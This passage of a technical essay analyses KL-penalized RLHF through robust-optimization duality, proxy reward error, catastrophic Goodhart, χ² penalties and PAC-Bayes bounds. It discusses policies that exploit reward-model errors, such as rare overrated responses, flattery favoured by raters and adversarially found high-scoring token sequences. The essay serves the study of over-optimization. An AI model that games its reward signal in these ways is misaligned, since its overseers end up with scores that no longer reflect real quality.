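The original reward violates this constraint, because setting r′ = r makes the sum equal to the number of actions. In the two-action example, the entropy objective is 1.654, and the worst reward function gives both actions 1.654, which is more than either action's original reward. The robustness guarantee is therefore that the agent will earn at least 1.654 if the rewards rise enough. A larger β requires a larger rise, and Eysenbach and Levine concluded that stronger regularization may make a policy less robust.

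Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by putting π0 back into the constraint. The set then contains the original reward and grows with β, and the adversary can lower some rewards and raise others. The objective's value is also easier to interpret because, at 0.961, it lies between the average reward under π0 and the reward of the best action, whereas 1.654 exceeds both.

Their version is more useful, since a robustness guarantee that excludes the reward the agent was trained on is of little interest. But both calculations are correct and concern the same policy. A constant that has no effect on behaviour changes which rewards the policy is "robust" to, and even reverses the apparent effect of β.

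The same objective can correspond to more than one set of reward changes, so you can't tell from the policy or the objective which set the designer had in mind. Brekelmans and colleagues compare their set with one from Esther Derman and co-authors (2021), who limit the change to each action's reward separately. The worst-case reward is the same in both analyses, but the separate limits give a smaller set with a different shape.

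### The objection that almost any penalty is robust

Jeremy Gillen's post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes limiting how hard an agent optimizes according to how reliable its estimate of value is. A commenter agreed that such trade-offs are worth making explicit, but objected that almost every regularization method is optimal for some robust optimization problem. The commenter gave a version of the duality for KL-penalized reinforcement learning as an example, and argued that the question is which method "more naturally captures the robust optimization problems we want solved in practice".

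Gillen agreed and asked how the formula followed from the KL penalty. No one answered in the thread, but the derivation above shows how. The commenter's formula sets β to 1 and requires the logarithm of the exponential average, summed over the steps of a trajectory, to be at most ε. This is the relaxed limit from the two-action example. Any ε lowers every policy's worst case by the same amount, so the commenter could have written "for every ε" instead of "for some ε".

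The objection is mathematically sound. Any convex penalty (with the same mild continuity condition) has a converse formula like the one for KL divergence, and the theorem of Husain and colleagues turns each such penalty into a game against an adversary. Suppose a manager arbitrarily deducts 2 points whenever an agent chooses an option whose name begins with Q. The agent is then exactly robust to the possibility that the score overrates all such options by up to 2 points. This robustness is a reason to adopt the penalty only if there are grounds to distrust options beginning with Q.

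There are exceptions, as the commenter's "almost" allows. The lowest expected reward over a fixed set of reward functions is always a concave function of the policy. An agent penalized for being unpredictable has a convex objective, so no fixed set can produce it. If the set may vary with the policy, even this objective can be produced, because the set for each policy can contain a single reward function whose expected value under that policy equals the objective.

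In regression, where the uncertainty concerns the data, the equivalence holds only for some descriptions of the uncertainty. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) gives the conditions for linear and matrix problems, and shows that the nuclear norm, a popular matrix penalty, arises directly from a robust problem. A specific description of the uncertainty may therefore not match any familiar penalty exactly, although a given penalty usually matches some description.

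The choice of divergence matters for the same reason. Brekelmans and colleagues also study α-divergences, a family that includes KL divergence in both orders. When two actions have rewards 1.1 and 0.8 and the penalty is weak, α = −1 gives a wider robust set than KL does. Setting α = 3 gives a stricter set, and the best policy under that penalty always takes the first action. A theorem of the same kind holds for each of these penalties, so the theorem alone is not a reason to prefer KL. The reason would have to come from the reward errors that the KL set contains.

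### Which reward errors the set covers

Let r* be the true reward, so that r − r* is the proxy error. For any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-c,\qquad c=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{(r-r^*)/\beta}\big].$$

The true reward function belongs to the strict robust set if c is zero or less. If c is positive and finite, the guarantee weakens by c. If the proxy error has too heavy an upper tail under π0, c is infinite and nothing is guaranteed. The table gives c for several errors a reward model might make, with β = 1.

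| Error in the score | Average overestimate under π0 | c |
|---|---|---|
| Every response is 2 too high | 2 | 2 |
| Half of π0's responses are 1 too high | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Normal errors across responses, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A one-in-a-million response is 9 too high | 0.000009 | 0.008 |
| A one-in-a-million response is 20 too high | 0.00002 | 6.19 |
| A response that π0 never gives is too high by any amount | 0 | 0 |

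The first and third errors both lie outside the strict set, although the first is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of responses. Again by Jensen's inequality, the strict set excludes any score that is right on average under π0 but wrong about individual responses. The developer of a well-calibrated reward model with ordinary random errors therefore needs the relaxed version of the guarantee and a rough estimate of c.

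The fourth row is the best argument for this particular set. Even if a reward model badly overrates a response that π0 hardly ever gives, the guarantee barely changes. Developers have good reason to expect such errors, because a reward model trained on responses from π0 gets few examples of the rare ones. The superstitious manager's penalty has no similar connection to how scores go wrong.

But the error tolerated on a rare action grows only logarithmically as the action becomes rarer. No reward function in the strict set lowers the reward of action a by more than β log(1/π0(a)), however much it raises the others. For an action with a one-in-a-million probability under π0, the limit is 13.8β. Beyond that limit, c grows almost one for one with the error, as in the fifth row.

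This is enough to make the guarantee too weak to be useful in the earlier example, where the reward model scores a one-in-a-million response 14β above all the others. Let β be 1 and the value of the other responses be zero, and suppose the response is actually worth −6, so that the reward model's error on it is 20. The penalized objective is 0.79, which looks like an improvement on π0. Subtracting 6.19 for the error guarantees only that the policy's true expected reward is at least −5.4. The trained policy gives the bad response 55% of the time and earns about −3.3, while π0 would earn almost exactly zero.

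The set also ignores how well people have checked each score. Suppose a hundred raters have confirmed the score of 1.1 in the two-action example, while the 0.8 is an unchecked estimate from the reward model. The agent takes the first action with probability 0.574. The probability would be the same if the raters had confirmed the 0.8 and the 1.1 were the unchecked estimate, although the case for caution about the first action would be much stronger. The robust set depends on how often π0 takes an action, which is at best an indirect measure of how much anyone knows about its reward. An ensemble of reward models can represent the difference, because its members' scores may be close together for one response and far apart for another.

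The KL set is the right one only if rarity under π0 is a good guide to where the score is unreliable. That is plausible when π0 produced the responses that people compared. It is less plausible when the comparisons came from a different model, or when the score is wrong about common responses. For example, if raters consistently prefer flattering answers and π0 flatters half the time, the reward model can overestimate half of π0's responses. If it overestimates them by 1, c is 0.62 at β = 1 and falls only to 0.51 at β = 10, close to the average overestimate of 0.5. With otherwise equal scores, the agent flatters 73% of the time at β = 1 and 52% at β = 10. The stronger penalty therefore limits how much flattery training adds, but it can't make the agent flatter less than π0 does.

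## How far proxy error can grow within a KL budget

The errors in a reward model matter most on responses that training makes more common. The distribution of errors under π0 determines the largest average error possible for any policy within a given KL divergence of π0. The formula for the worst case over a KL ball gives this maximum, with π0 as the nominal distribution. Here the agent's own optimizer shifts the distribution, rather than an adversary, so a limit on KL(π‖π0) directly limits this self-induced shift.

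### The largest possible average error

Write e(a) = r(a) − r*(a) for the proxy error of action a. Treating −e as the reward in the dual formula and reversing the signs gives

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]=\inf_{\beta>0}\Big\{\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\,e(a)/\beta}\big]+\beta\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

If the error is normal under π0 with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the right side is σ√(2ε). With σ = 0.5, a policy within 8 nats of π0 has a mean error of at most 2.

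Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest score, gives a sense of how large 8 nats is. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the resulting policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats from π0. Choosing the best of about 8,100 responses therefore moves the policy at most 8 nats from π0.

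The penalized version is the relaxed guarantee from the previous section. A policy's true reward is at least its penalized value, E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0), minus an error term, β log E_π0[exp(e/β)]. This bound holds for all policies at once, so it needs no correction when a training algorithm finds the policy by searching for high scores.

The β in the bound can also differ from the β used in training. In the earlier example, a reward model overrated a one-in-a-million response by 20, and training at β = 1 produced a policy that gives this response 55% of the time. The bound guarantees a true reward of at least −5.4 at β = 1 and at least −3.3 at β = 1.43. The policy's true reward is −3.3. The bound is exact at β = 1.43 because the error takes only two values, so the trained policy is also the worst policy at its distance from π0.

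### Actual error and worst-case error

The average error usually grows less than the formula allows, because the agent tilts π0 towards a high score, which is the sum of the true reward and the error, while an adversary would tilt it towards high error alone. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal under π0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A KL-penalized agent that moves 8 nats from π0 raises its average score by 4.47, of which 3.58 is true reward and 0.89 is error. An adversary with the same KL budget could raise the average error by 2.

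There is also a lower limit on the error. Let π* be the policy that the agent would have chosen at the same β if it had known the true reward. Mroueh shows, in effect, that the trained policy's average error is at least

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{\,e(a)/\beta}\big].$$

The proof compares the maximum of the penalized objective under r with its maximum under r*. The trained policy attains the maximum under r, and its value under r* cannot exceed the maximum under r*, so the error is at least the difference between the two maxima, which is exactly the lower limit. In the normal example, this limit is 0.45, half the actual error. It is larger when the score overrates the responses that π* favours. Mroueh uses this to explain why, in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality fell behind the score as the policy moved away from π0.

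### How the limit depends on the tail

The next table gives the largest possible increase in mean error for three distributions of error under π0. The normal and exponential errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The third error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1.

| KL budget (nats) | Normal | Exponential | Tail of 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 | unlimited |
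| 1 | 1.41 | 2.15 | unlimited |
| 8 | 4.00 | 10.4 | unlimited |

For normal errors, the limit grows with the square root of the budget. Mroueh gives the same rate for any variable whose exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal variable. For a wider class that includes exponential variables, the limit is √(2σ²ε) + cε, where σ² and c describe the tail, so it grows roughly in proportion to the budget when the budget is large. Mroueh applies these bounds to the score and concludes that a better training algorithm could not get more reward from the same KL divergence. When applied to the error, the bounds limit how much of that reward can be false.

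The last column follows from Hu and Hong's theorem, which makes the worst expected loss infinite when the loss is heavy-tailed. Under π0, an error above 10,000 has a probability of one in a hundred million. Raising that probability to 0.1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats and adds at least 10 to the mean error. Raising the probability of an error above one million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

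### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this reasoning to language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that if a score is heavy-tailed under π0, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π0.

Their construction generalizes the shifts just described. It raises the probability of a score above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean when t is large. If the tail is heavy, the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, however large c is.

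A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we still need to find a model that has the required distribution over whole texts. Each token is simply added to the text so far, and the score depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues show that, under these conditions, a token-by-token policy can reproduce the distribution, and the divergence over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token.

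If the true reward is light-tailed, its mean can hardly change under such a policy. For example, if the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the error has the 1/x² tail, the shift of 0.01 nats described above adds at least 10 to the mean error but changes the mean true reward by at most 0.15. Almost all of the increase in the score then comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which heavy optimization leaves the true reward nearly unchanged, catastrophic Goodhart.

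The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed score, the KL-penalized objective has no maximum at any β, so the outcome depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, which would still allow real improvement. They expect worse results when developers adjust β to hold the divergence at a target, because the agent can then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme.

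They tested this on a one-billion-parameter language model, adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to its reward and targeting a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was readable but used "the" more than usual. Later the text was mostly "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. Because the bonus was artificial and the rewards were not clipped, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but is not evidence that ordinary reward models have heavy-tailed errors.

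### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues reach a much more hopeful conclusion for light-tailed errors. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. Because the two are independent and the exponential of a sum is a product, tilting π0 by (r* + e)/β tilts the true reward by r*/β and the error by e/β, separately. As β falls, the mean of the true reward therefore rises towards its highest possible value, regardless of how the error changes.

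However, the theorem requires slightly more than light tails. An exponential error with mean 1 is light-tailed, but the tilted policy exists only for β above 1. If the true reward is standard normal, its mean under the tilted policy approaches 1 as β falls towards 1. At β = 1.01, the mean true reward is 0.99 and the mean error is 101. The conclusion holds if every exponential moment of the error is finite, as it is for normal errors.

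Simulations of best-of-N sampling in *Whether or Where?* (2026) show the same three patterns. Average true quality kept rising with N, for N up to 512, when the error was normal. It levelled off with Laplace errors, which have exponential tails. With errors from t-distributions, whose tails follow power laws, it rose and then fell in every test where the power was 6 or less. With a power of 30 it had not fallen by N = 512, although theory predicts that it eventually will. The class of the tail determines what happens in the limit, but a developer with a fixed budget also needs to know how large the errors are.

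Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and assuming only that the error is unbiased is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. The error is zero if the true reward lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and normal with mean zero and variance 4 if it lies inside. The score is therefore right on average for any given true reward, but extreme scores come almost entirely from responses inside that range with large errors. As the score grows, the mean true reward of these responses tends to 1, not the zero given in the paper, because responses with a true reward near 1 need slightly less error to reach the same score. With either limit, the mean true reward stays bounded, and so does that of the KL-penalized policy as β falls.

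Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually fell during training, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Dependence between the two could also explain this result. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors tend to have features people dislike. They conclude that, whatever the reason for the decline, the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF so far.

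### Measurements of reward models

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that the language model Llama 2 7B-chat generated. Scores looked roughly normal for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, which made the result ambiguous, but Llama's text is closer to what a real reference policy produces.

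Random samples seldom include extreme scores, so the researchers also used an automated search to find token sequences that Starling rated highly. The highest-rated sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama.

The paper reports that such a policy would gain 0.02571 in reward, calculated as 1% of 2.2377 − 0.3329. That expression equals 0.019. Adding the two numbers gives 0.02571, so Llama's average reward was probably −0.3329 and the paper left out a minus sign. (The printed formula for the divergence has a similar error, though 13.35 is right.) Either gain is tiny for so large a divergence. With 13.35 nats, a policy could instead produce only the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses by reward.

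These results are reassuring about the two reward models, but they concern the score, whereas the bound depends on the error. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the error could be heavy-tailed even when the score is light-tailed, if the true reward offset the error, though they consider this unlikely.

A sample of 16,000 also provides little information about rarer responses, which matter at realistic budgets. With 8 nats, a policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-hundred-million response to 47%. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that the 2024 study did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, or check whether its estimates were stable. Fitting that model to the top 1% of 16,000 scores would give an estimate of the tail's shape with a standard error of about 0.08, by the usual formula. That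 is too imprecise to reliably distinguish an exponential tail, which has a shape of 0, from a 1/x⁷ tail, which has a shape of 0.14, even though the worst case is finite only for the exponential tail.

A language model with a limited context has finitely many possible outputs, so any reward on them is bounded and, strictly speaking, light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches high enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. A bound makes the worst case finite, but it can still be large. If the error with the 1/x² tail were capped at 10,000, moving 0.1% of the probability to that value would still add 10 to the mean.

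In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test heavier tails, they raised the reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes. They used scores from a stronger reward model to stand in for true quality, and under a KL penalty these scores first rose and then collapsed.

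In another experiment, they trained a language model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by searching for any token sequence with a high score, sensible or not. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and scores from an independent reward model eventually fell. So a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme scores to text that an optimizer finds. But the attack ignored the prompt, and the heavy tail appeared in rewards during the attack, whereas the KL bound depends on the tail under π0, where such sequences may be too rare to matter.

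### Replacing KL with χ²

A developer could clip scores to prevent extreme values. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce new errors when the true reward is heavy-tailed, since a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to limit its losses beyond the clipping threshold.

Another option is to change the penalty. Call C = E_π[π/π0] the coverage coefficient of π. It equals one plus the Pearson χ² divergence of π from π0, and it is large when π often takes actions that π0 rarely takes. Let M be the mean squared error of the score under π0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

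$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\le\sqrt{C\,M},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,C-\frac{M}{2\beta}$$

for every β above zero. The exponential moment has given way to a mean square, which is finite for many heavy-tailed errors. In the 1/x² example, the shift that cost 0.01 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100. (That error has an infinite mean square, so even here the bound fails, but a tail of 1/x³ is light enough.)

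Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, favour the χ² penalty for a different reason. They worry that a reward model trained on n comparisons of responses from π0 can be accurate on average but wrong about responses missing from the data. They assume bounded rewards, so their argument does not involve heavy tails.

Suppose π0 gives a certain response once in n times, and the model overrates that response by R. A sample of n responses from π0 has about a 37% chance of missing it. The mean squared error is R²/n, so in the χ² bound β can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and both deductions shrink with it for a policy with fixed coverage. In the KL bound, the error term is about β log(1 + exp(R/β)/n), which stays small only if β is at least about R/log n. The KL penalty must therefore remain strong even with a lot of data, which keeps the agent from using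 what it has learned from the data. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with these rates, where the shortfall from the best policy shrinks as 1/√n with their method but only as 1/log n with a KL-based one, even at the best β.

Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to human comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO works because the reward can be recovered from a KL-penalized policy as β log(π/π0) plus a constant. χPO replaces log(π/π0) with π/π0 + log(π/π0), the corresponding expression for a penalty that combines χ² and KL. The penalty includes KL because a policy with a pure χ² penalty can give an action zero probability, which would make that action's reward impossible to recover.

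With rewards between 0 and R, the combined penalty lets χPO's ideal policy multiply any response's probability by at most roughly 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under KL alone. In the earlier example, the reward model scores a one-in-a-million response 14 above the rest. At β = 1, the KL-penalized agent gives that response 55% of the time, while an agent with the combined penalty gives it about 12 times in a million. If the high score were correct, though, the agent with the combined penalty would miss nearly all of the benefit, earning 0.0002 on average compared with 7.6 for the KL-penalized agent.

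With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall relative to any chosen policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient. Poor coverage of other policies can weaken DPO's guarantee but not this one. However, the constant of proportionality includes a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5. The guarantee also assumes that the learner's policy class includes the best policy under the combined penalty.

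Huang and colleagues compared the methods on a summarization task, with these win rates:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row uses the settings that other researchers usually choose for DPO, and the difference there is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it keeps working when β is too small or training continues too long.

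Zhang and colleagues study a family of penalties based on the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α. At α = 1 it is the KL divergence, and at α = 2 it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. They prove that for any order above 1, a fixed budget limits the gain in reward even if the tail falls off as slowly as exp(−x^θ) for some small positive θ. The theorem does not cover power-law tails, though a high enough order also limits the gain for those with a finite mean. In both of their experiments, the stronger reward model's scores levelled off under these penalties instead of collapsing. However, they used the same β throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the improvement may come from a heavier penalty.

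The χ² guarantee also depends on π0 having produced the responses that people compared, which is why the coverage coefficient is relevant. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) observe in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that this is often false in practice. UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers cannot see. A response can then be common under π0 but rare in the data, so neither a KL nor a χ² penalty discourages it. Barla and colleagues instead train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour responses that all of them rate well. Their guarantee does not require knowing the source of the responses, but it covers only problems small enough to treat every prompt and response separately.

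## The case from generalization bounds

The guarantees for a changed reward function depend on the distribution of the proxy error under π0, which an agent rarely knows. Statisticians instead derive a limit on the error from assumptions about how the data arose. In PAC-Bayes bounds, this limit contains a KL divergence. The version below goes back to Olivier Catoni, whose monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) applies such bounds to exponential tilts of a prior. The proof follows Alquier.

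### Four steps to the bound

Let ℓ(h) be the true loss of a predictor h, its expected loss on a new example, and let ℓ̂(h) be its average loss on m independent examples. Every loss lies between 0 and C, which in this section is the range of the loss, not the coverage coefficient. Before seeing the examples, the learner fixes a prior ρ0 over predictors and a number t > 0. After seeing them, the learner chooses a distribution ρ over predictors and predicts with a random draw from it.

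The proof begins with a change of measure. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula with ρ0 as the nominal distribution and f = t(ℓ − ℓ̂) gives, for every ρ,

$$t\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[\ell-\hat\ell]\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)+\log Z,\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}\big[e^{t(\ell(h)-\hat\ell(h))}\big].$$

Z depends on the sample and the prior but not on ρ. A bound on Z therefore holds for every ρ at once, including one the learner finds by a long search through the data.

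The next step averages Z over all the samples that the learner might have drawn. Z is already an average over predictors, so this is a double average, and its order can be exchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}}[Z]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}}\big[e^{t(\ell(h)-\hat\ell(h))}\big].$$

On the right, h is a fixed predictor that does not depend on the sample. The exchange is valid only if the learner chose ρ0 without looking at the data. Suppose a million predictors guess the results of fair coin flips. Each has a true loss of 0.5, but the luckiest will typically be wrong on only about 42% of 1,000 examples. If the learner then concentrates both ρ0 and ρ on that predictor, the divergence is zero, and the finished formula with δ = 0.05 would limit the excess of true over sample loss to 0.039, although the actual excess is about 0.08. If ρ0 is instead uniform and fixed in advance,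 the divergence is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, and the limit is 0.092.

Hoeffding's lemma then bounds the inner average. If a random variable has mean zero and stays within an interval of length C, its moment generating function at s is at most exp(s²C²/8). For a fixed h, ℓ − ℓ̂ is an average of m independent variables of this kind. Setting s = t/m and multiplying the m factors shows that the inner average is at most exp(t²C²/(8m)) for every h.

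Last comes Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative variable exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. So log Z is at most t²C²/(8m) + log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this into the first step and dividing by t gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\ell-\hat\ell]\ \le\ \frac{tC^2}{8m}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)+\log(1/\delta)}{t}\qquad\text{for every }\rho.$$

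### The Gibbs posterior

The resulting bound on the true loss depends on ρ only through the sum E_ρ[ℓ̂] + KL(ρ‖ρ0)/t. Minimizing this sum is KL-penalized choice with the negative sample loss as the reward and 1/t as β. The solution is ρ0 tilted by −tℓ̂, which statisticians call the Gibbs posterior. For fixed t, no other randomized predictor has a smaller bound of this form.

A better guarantee does not always mean a better predictor. With M predictors, a uniform prior and the best t, the true loss of the Gibbs posterior is at most the lowest sample loss plus C√(log(M/δ)/(2m)). Alquier shows that a learner who takes the predictor with the lowest sample loss, with no penalty, has the same guarantee. For that learner, t appears only in the proof, but it determines how the Gibbs posterior behaves, so a bad choice of t makes the Gibbs posterior's predictions worse as well as its bound.

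The KL term improves the bound more when many predictors are alike. Seldin points out that similar predictors tend to do well by chance on the same samples, so their number overstates the risk of choosing among them. Suppose that 1,000 of the million predictors are nearly identical and all do well. Spreading ρ evenly over them gives a KL term of 6.9 nats, compared with 13.8 for picking a single one, and with 1,000 examples the margin falls from 0.092 to 0.070. A prior that already favours good predictors has a similar effect.

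### The price of a nat

For a given divergence, the best t and the bound it gives are

$$t=\frac{1}{C}\sqrt{8m\big(\mathrm{KL}+\log\tfrac1\delta\big)},\qquad \mathbb{E}_\rho[\ell-\hat\ell]\le C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

(Alquier's printed formula for t in the finite case has the logarithm in the denominator, but the bound he draws from it agrees with this one.) With C = 1, a divergence of 10 nats and δ = 0.05, the figures are:

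| Sample size m | Best t | Bound on true minus sample loss | Price of a nat, 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,020 | 0.025 | 0.00098 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,200 | 0.0025 | 0.000098 |

With a hundred times as much data, the penalty for each nat of divergence from the prior falls to a tenth. The prior has less influence because the sample loss is more reliable. For example, take two predictors that are equally likely under the prior and whose sample losses differ by 0.001. The Gibbs posterior favours the one with the lower loss by about 2.8 to 1 at the smaller sample size and by about 27,000 to 1 at the larger.

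The best t depends on the divergence, which the learner doesn't know in advance. One option is to list ten values of t beforehand and prove the bound for each at δ/10, which adds log 10, or 2.3, to the divergence. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives a strengthened version of Catoni's bound that holds for all t at once. This version adds at most log(2√m) to the divergence, where m is the sample size. At m = 10,000 that is 5.3, which would raise the bound in the example from 0.025 to 0.030. The Gibbs posterior remains optimal, and the learner can alternate between improving ρ and improving t.

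Constants matter a good deal at these sample sizes. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, quote the inequality that David McAllester proved in 1999, which gives 0.047 in the same example. They also explain that the bound can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m under a Bernstein condition. This condition requires the variance of the difference between a predictor's loss and the best predictor's loss to be at most a constant times the mean of that difference. The penalty per nat of KL divergence then also falls in proportion to 1/m.

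Under that condition, Wang and Yang replace the separate terms for fit and divergence with a single integral over the parameters. For a regular model with d parameters and m examples, the resulting bound is roughly (d/2) log(m)/m. Many large models are not regular, because whole families of parameter values produce the same predictions. For these models, a smaller number called the real log canonical threshold replaces d/2. With 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, the regular formula gives 0.46, up to constants. If the threshold were 20, the bound would be 0.018. Wang and Yang derive such bounds analytically for matrix completion and for neural networks.

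### Reading the divergence off the training error

*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2026) studies networks large enough to fit any labels, even random ones, so the test error can't be inferred from a training error near zero. Earlier bounds for the Gibbs posterior, of order t/m or its square root, are the same for real and random labels and are uninformative once t exceeds m.

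Maurer and colleagues use an identity from statistical mechanics. Let ρ_s be the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature s. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\,\|\,\rho_0)=\int_0^t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_s}[\hat\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[\hat\ell]\Big)\,ds.$$

The divergence is the area between the training-error curve and its final level as s rises from zero to t. If the error drops quickly, many predictors under the prior already fit the data fairly well, and the area is small. With random labels, only a tiny share of predictors fit, so the error drops slowly and the area is large. When a predictor drawn from the Gibbs posterior has no training error, and the losses lie between 0 and 1, its true loss is with high probability at most 2(A + log(2√m/δ))/m, where A is the area. At m = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, an area of 100 gives a bound of 0.11, and an area of 1,000 gives a useless bound slightly above 1.

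Maurer and colleagues plotted the curves for a network with 400,000 parameters and 2,000 images of handwritten digits, and the curve for true labels fell much faster. On three image data sets, their bounds came close to the test error for true labels and stayed above it for random ones. However, these bounds are not proven to hold, because nobody can sample exactly from the Gibbs posterior of a neural network, and the known guarantees for approximate samplers are too weak for a rigorous computation of the area. The researchers therefore calibrated the area with a heuristic that uses the true error on random labels, which is one half.

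So the KL term can measure how far a learner had to search to fit the sample. But all these results assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and their divergence is between distributions over predictors.

### When the predictor is an action

To justify a penalty on actions, the bound has to apply with an action in the role of h, the policy as ρ and π0 as ρ0. That can happen. Suppose a charity sends out letters chosen at random from a stock of drafts, with its usual mix as π0. It asks 1,000 people to rate every draft from 0 to 1. The average rating r̂(a) of each draft is then a mean of 1,000 independent ratings, and all four steps go through:

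$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{t}-\frac{t}{8m}-\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{t}.$$

The policy with the best guarantee is π0 tilted by t r̂, which is KL-penalized choice with β = 1/t. If the charity expects to move about 3 nats from its usual mix, the best t is about 219 and β is about 0.0046. If one draft is rated 0.01 higher than another, this tilt multiplies its odds against the other by about 9.

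This argument starts from the same inequality as the relaxed guarantee for a changed reward. In that guarantee, someone had to estimate the unknown deduction c for proxy error. Because people rated every draft in this case, the remaining steps bound c by t/(8m) + log(1/δ)/t.

Both conditions behind that limit are hard to meet in RLHF. The first is that the developer must fix π0 before collecting the reward data. A developer breaks this condition by training a model on a set of comparisons, adopting the result as the new π0, and training again on the same comparisons, just as the learner did by choosing a prior after seeing the coin flips.

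The more serious difficulty is that raters see only a tiny share of the responses a language model can produce, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest. For a response unlike any that people compared, r̂ is not an average of independent ratings, so Hoeffding's lemma does not apply to it. The error in r̂ for that response needn't shrink as people compare more of the other responses.

### Many prompts

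A language model also has to respond to many different prompts. The hypothesis could be a map h that assigns one response to each prompt, with ρ a distribution over maps. Drawing h from ρ and responding to prompt x with h(x) gives a policy π(y|x). The KL divergence in the bound is between distributions over whole maps.

This divergence can be far larger than the penalty in training. If the prior draws the responses to different prompts independently, the divergence over maps is at least the sum of the divergences at the individual prompts, whereas the RLHF objective contains their average. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely prompts and the policy's divergence from π0 is 0.1 nats at each. The average in the training objective is then 0.1 nats, but the divergence in the bound is at least 1,000 nats. With 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the margin is at least 0.22, whereas mistakenly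 using 0.1 in the formula gives 0.012.

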